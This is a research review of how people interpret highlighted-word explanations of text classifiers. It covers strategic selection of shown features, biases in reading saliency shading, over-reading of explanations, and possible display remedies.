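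The naive reader handles the visible facts correctly. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that, in a closely related model, such a reader updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, except that they falsely assume the selection is independent of the evidence.

A sophisticated reader has to know the rule for choosing which feature to show. Suppose there are two features, A and B, and the rule is to show a good one if there is one, and to show B if both are good. A reader who sees "A is good" can then infer that B is bad.

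People seem to differ in whether they account for evidence they cannot see. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Enke in which participants estimated an unknown quantity from signals, some of which were hidden from them. Most participants either ignored this selection completely or accounted for it fully. A one-sentence hint to pay attention to the unseen signals halved the number who ignored it. The signals were randomly drawn balls, so the size of the effect may not carry over to highlighted words.

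### Rules designed for the wrong reader

A highlighting rule that works perfectly for a sophisticated reader can fail badly for a naive one. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a small feature is 0 or 1, and a large one is 0 or some odd number, say 9. The reader sees one feature and estimates both, and the estimates are scored by squared error. The rule shows the small feature if the two add up to an odd number and the large one otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees that the small feature is 1 knows that the large one must be 0, and can work out the hidden feature in every other case as well. A naive reader guesses 4.5 for the large feature whenever it is hidden, and has an average error of 10.25. Always showing the large feature would reduce that error to 0.25. Replacing 9 with larger odd numbers widens the gap without limit.

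Treating a sophisticated reader as naive can cause just as large a loss as the opposite mistake. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 9. For a naive reader, no rule does better than always showing the first feature. For a sophisticated reader, that rule gives an average loss of 20.25, because the choice of feature never varies and so conveys nothing. Showing the first feature when the two are equal and the second when they differ would reduce this reader's loss to zero.

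Designing for a sophisticated reader is also much harder computationally. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if all features are yes/no and the rule may show only one. Changing what the rule shows in one case alters what the reader infers from the same display in other cases, so the designer can't treat cases separately. For a naive reader, the designer can take each case separately, try every allowed set of features, and pick the one that leaves the reader with the smallest error. With 43 features and a limit of three, there are 13,288 sets to try for each case.

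Showing a naive reader more features can make the reader's estimates less accurate. Suppose two yes/no features are never both 1, and the other three combinations are equally likely. If both are 0, a reader who sees neither guesses 1/3 for each, for a total squared error of 2/9. A reader who sees that the first is 0 correctly raises the guess for the second to 1/2, which is further from its true value, and the total squared error rises to 1/4.

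Guo and Spiess also simulated readers using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. The simulated reader saw some of each home's 43 characteristics other than price, then estimated the price and everything else. Price had half the weight in the loss, and a reader who saw nothing had a loss of 1. The table gives the naive reader's loss.

| Characteristics shown | Same ones for every home | Chosen for each home |
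|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing characteristics for each home helped a great deal, and showing ten well-chosen ones worked better than showing all 43. Guo and Spiess say this is because weakly related characteristics add noise to the price estimate. Another reason is probably that the rule uses the real price to pick whatever most reduces the reader's error on that home. If a home costs more than its size suggests, the rule can leave out the size and show something that pushes the estimate up. An algorithm that didn't know the price couldn't do this, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

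With three characteristics chosen for each home, the sophisticated reader had a lower loss than the naive reader on artificial homes drawn from the simulation's own statistical model (0.23 against 0.27), but a slightly higher loss on real homes (0.26 against 0.25). Guo and Spiess attribute the higher loss to real homes not fitting the statistical model. Drawing inferences from a selection therefore helps only readers whose assumptions about the rule and the cases are roughly correct.

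### From facts about a case to beliefs about a model

The reader in Guo and Spiess wants to know the hidden facts of a case, whereas someone reading a highlighted film review can usually see the unmarked words and wants to know how the classifier used them. The distinction between the two readers still applies, but what the reader doesn't know is now how the classifier behaves.

Suppose the selector marks the shortest highlight that passes verification, and it marks "extraordinarily horrendous". A naive reader learns that these two words pass when the rest of the review is blanked out. A sophisticated reader also learns that no single word in the review, including "horrendous", would pass, because the selector would have marked that word instead. This further conclusion wouldn't follow if the selector marked the most sensible-looking highlight that passes, and the reader can't tell from the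 highlight which rule the selector used.

Encoding relies on the same gap. A selector encodes when its choice of words carries more information about the label than the words themselves do, and the odd-or-even rule above is a pure case. A predictor trained on one selector's highlights becomes a sophisticated reader of that selector. EVAL-X, which learned from random masks, is a naive reader, and so is a person who looks at the highlighted words without knowing the code. A highlight can therefore work very well for the predictor and still convey nothing to the person it is meant to inform.

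Guo and Spiess's numerical results don't apply here because they assume that the reader knows how common each kind of case is, but nobody knows how common each kind of classifier is. Guo and Spiess also assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing. An employer defending a decision may want something different from the reader, and Guo and Spiess note that a designer with other aims could mislead by choosing which true facts to show.

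### How people read coloured words

A reader can also misjudge the highlighting itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with every word given a shade between white and red. The participants believed that the shading showed each word's importance to a sentiment model, but it was random. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two equally red words should have received the same rating on average, whatever the words were.

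Readers' ratings depended on more than the highlighting. Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell again. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones, and ratings drifted upwards over the session. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating how important the word seemed to them, rather than what they had been asked to rate. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter.

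Schuff and colleagues estimated these effects on a continuous scale that underlies the seven ratings. Shading moved ratings by more than ten units, while word length and the other distortions each moved them by roughly one unit or less. People are therefore unlikely to rate a pale word above a dark one because of its length, but these distortions could easily reverse the order of two words with similar shades.

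Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Only the effect of word length appeared in all three studies. In German, a capital first letter raised ratings by 0.41 units. Capitalizing the whole word raised them by 1.91, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effect of emotional words appeared only in the first study. Real scores tend to be higher for emotional words, which may have made a separate effect harder to detect.

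Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether a word's shade changes how important its neighbour looks, for example whether the shade of "New" affects "York". They used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia, and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random shades, people rated a word closer to the shade of the word on its left when the two formed a phrase. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important beside a darker one.

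Fitted ratings varied by about one unit for left neighbours in the same phrase and by about 0.6 for unrelated left neighbours. Some of the evidence is borderline, with p-values of 0.038 for left neighbours in a phrase and 0.049 for unrelated right neighbours. With SHAP scores, the right neighbour in a phrase mattered instead, and it could raise or lower the rating. It seems fairly safe to conclude that neighbours influence ratings, but not to predict the direction of the effect for a given phrase.

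All of these experiments used graded shades. Yes/no highlights might remove some of the distortions, since readers would have no shades to compare, but a long marked word would still cover more of the page than a short one. The experiments also didn't define "important to the model". They measured how important people thought a word was, not whether they thought it was sufficient, necessary or merely helpful.

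### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested what people believe an explanation has told them. Their 200 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw explanations of simple models that predict the risk of a disease. The models were transparent, so the explanations were certain to be accurate. There were four types:

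- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, which gives a small change that would alter the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. For example, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

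| Explanation | Right about what it shows | Right about what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the coefficients of Xuan and colleagues' statistical model. With three possible answers, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four explanations. They over-read the two explanations they understood best more than the other two. Participants who did well on what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what the explanations left open. For the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than those who realised they couldn't.

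The study used only one statement of each kind per explanation, so the differences between explanations may partly reflect the choice of statements. It also used tables of medical data, not text. But a highlight, like the bar chart, is easy to take in and leaves out the direction and size of any effect. A reader who assumes that deleting "horrendous" would flip the label makes much the same mistake as someone who takes a tall bar for insulin to mean that more insulin raises the risk.

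A highlight can contain enough text for a model to make a prediction but too little to help a person anticipate it. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), people tried to predict a model's label for a film review from highlighted text alone. They were right 61% of the time when a trained system had selected 10% of the review, compared with 63% when the text was selected at random. The study suggests that people need to see about 40% of a review.

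### Testing the summary and evidence readings

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed the summary and evidence readings as expectations that people could reasonably have. A search found no experiments that directly tested whether readers do have them. Readers may also interpret highlights in other ways. Schuff and colleagues cite research on why people mark text themselves, which they do, among other reasons, to flag passages that are surprising, contradictory or easy to forget.

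The closest evidence comes from *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), in which 166 people saw two explanations of a system that detects fake reviews, one with highlighted words and one written by a language model. Some participants' comments treated the explanations as being about the review ("it shows whether the review is good"), others treated them as being about the system's reasoning, and many combined the two. This differs from the split between summary and evidence, but it matters for both, because a reader who thinks the highlights describe the review may not be drawing any conclusion about the model.

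A direct test could borrow Xuan and colleagues' format. Participants would see a highlighted review and judge statements such as "changing this unmarked sentence could not have affected the decision" and "the system had already decided when it chose these words", with "impossible to infer" as an option. People with the summary reading should accept the first statement, and people with the evidence reading should accept the second. Telling some participants whether the system chose the words before or after it decided would show whether their reading depends on knowing the process or only on how the highlight looks.

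### Remedies

The only remedies these studies tested were changes to the display. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues compared ordinary shading with bars above each word and with corrected shading. The bars took up the same space regardless of word length. The corrected shading used the first study's results to darken words that people were likely to underrate and lighten those they were likely to overrate.

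The bars almost eliminated the effect of word length. With the corrected shading, length still distorted readers' ratings, but in a different way. The correction flattened the upward drift over the session, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the drift was not statistically significant for ordinary shading in the same study. Neither display removed most of the other distortions. Even with bars, people rated words relative to the rest of the sentence, although the fixed scale from 0 to 1 was supposed to prevent that.

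Another drawback of corrected shading is that two words with the same score can get different shades. Because the correction is meant for the average reader, it would mislead someone who reads the shades accurately. People can also perceive the scores more accurately without understanding what they mean. Xuan and colleagues presented importance scores in a bar chart, and people still read too much into them.

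Another remedy is to put a note beside the highlight saying what was and wasn't tested, such as "With all other words blanked out, the classifier still answered 'negative'. We did not test whether it used the other words." One of Naveed and colleagues' participants asked for something similar, a short note saying why the highlighted words were relevant. Enke's hint is an encouraging precedent because it drew attention to what people could not see. The second sentence of the example note may matter more than the first, because most of Xuan and colleagues' participants were given a short description of what each explanation showed and still drew conclusions that went beyond it. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly, but none of these studies measured whether such a note prevents misreading.

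The note has to report the check, and a fluent account of the model's reasons is no substitute. Participants in Naveed and colleagues' study clearly preferred the written explanations to the highlights. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written version, the average was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. But the language model that wrote the explanations had instructions to refer to the cues people use to judge reviews, and nobody checked whether the classifier used those cues. Such explanations could make a false account of the classifier more convincing.

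A system could also show the checks that failed. For the review of the film about Iran, it might report that "disappointed" passes when the other words are blank, but that the full review becomes positive when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". Readers would then not have to infer what the selector left out, which naive readers don't do. These studies did not test this remedy either. A long list could backfire, since people who saw Xuan and colleagues' complete models were right only half the time about what they were shown. A short list brings back the problem of selection, because someone has to choose which failures to show. If the system shows three failures out of forty, it should also give the total and the rule that picked those three.
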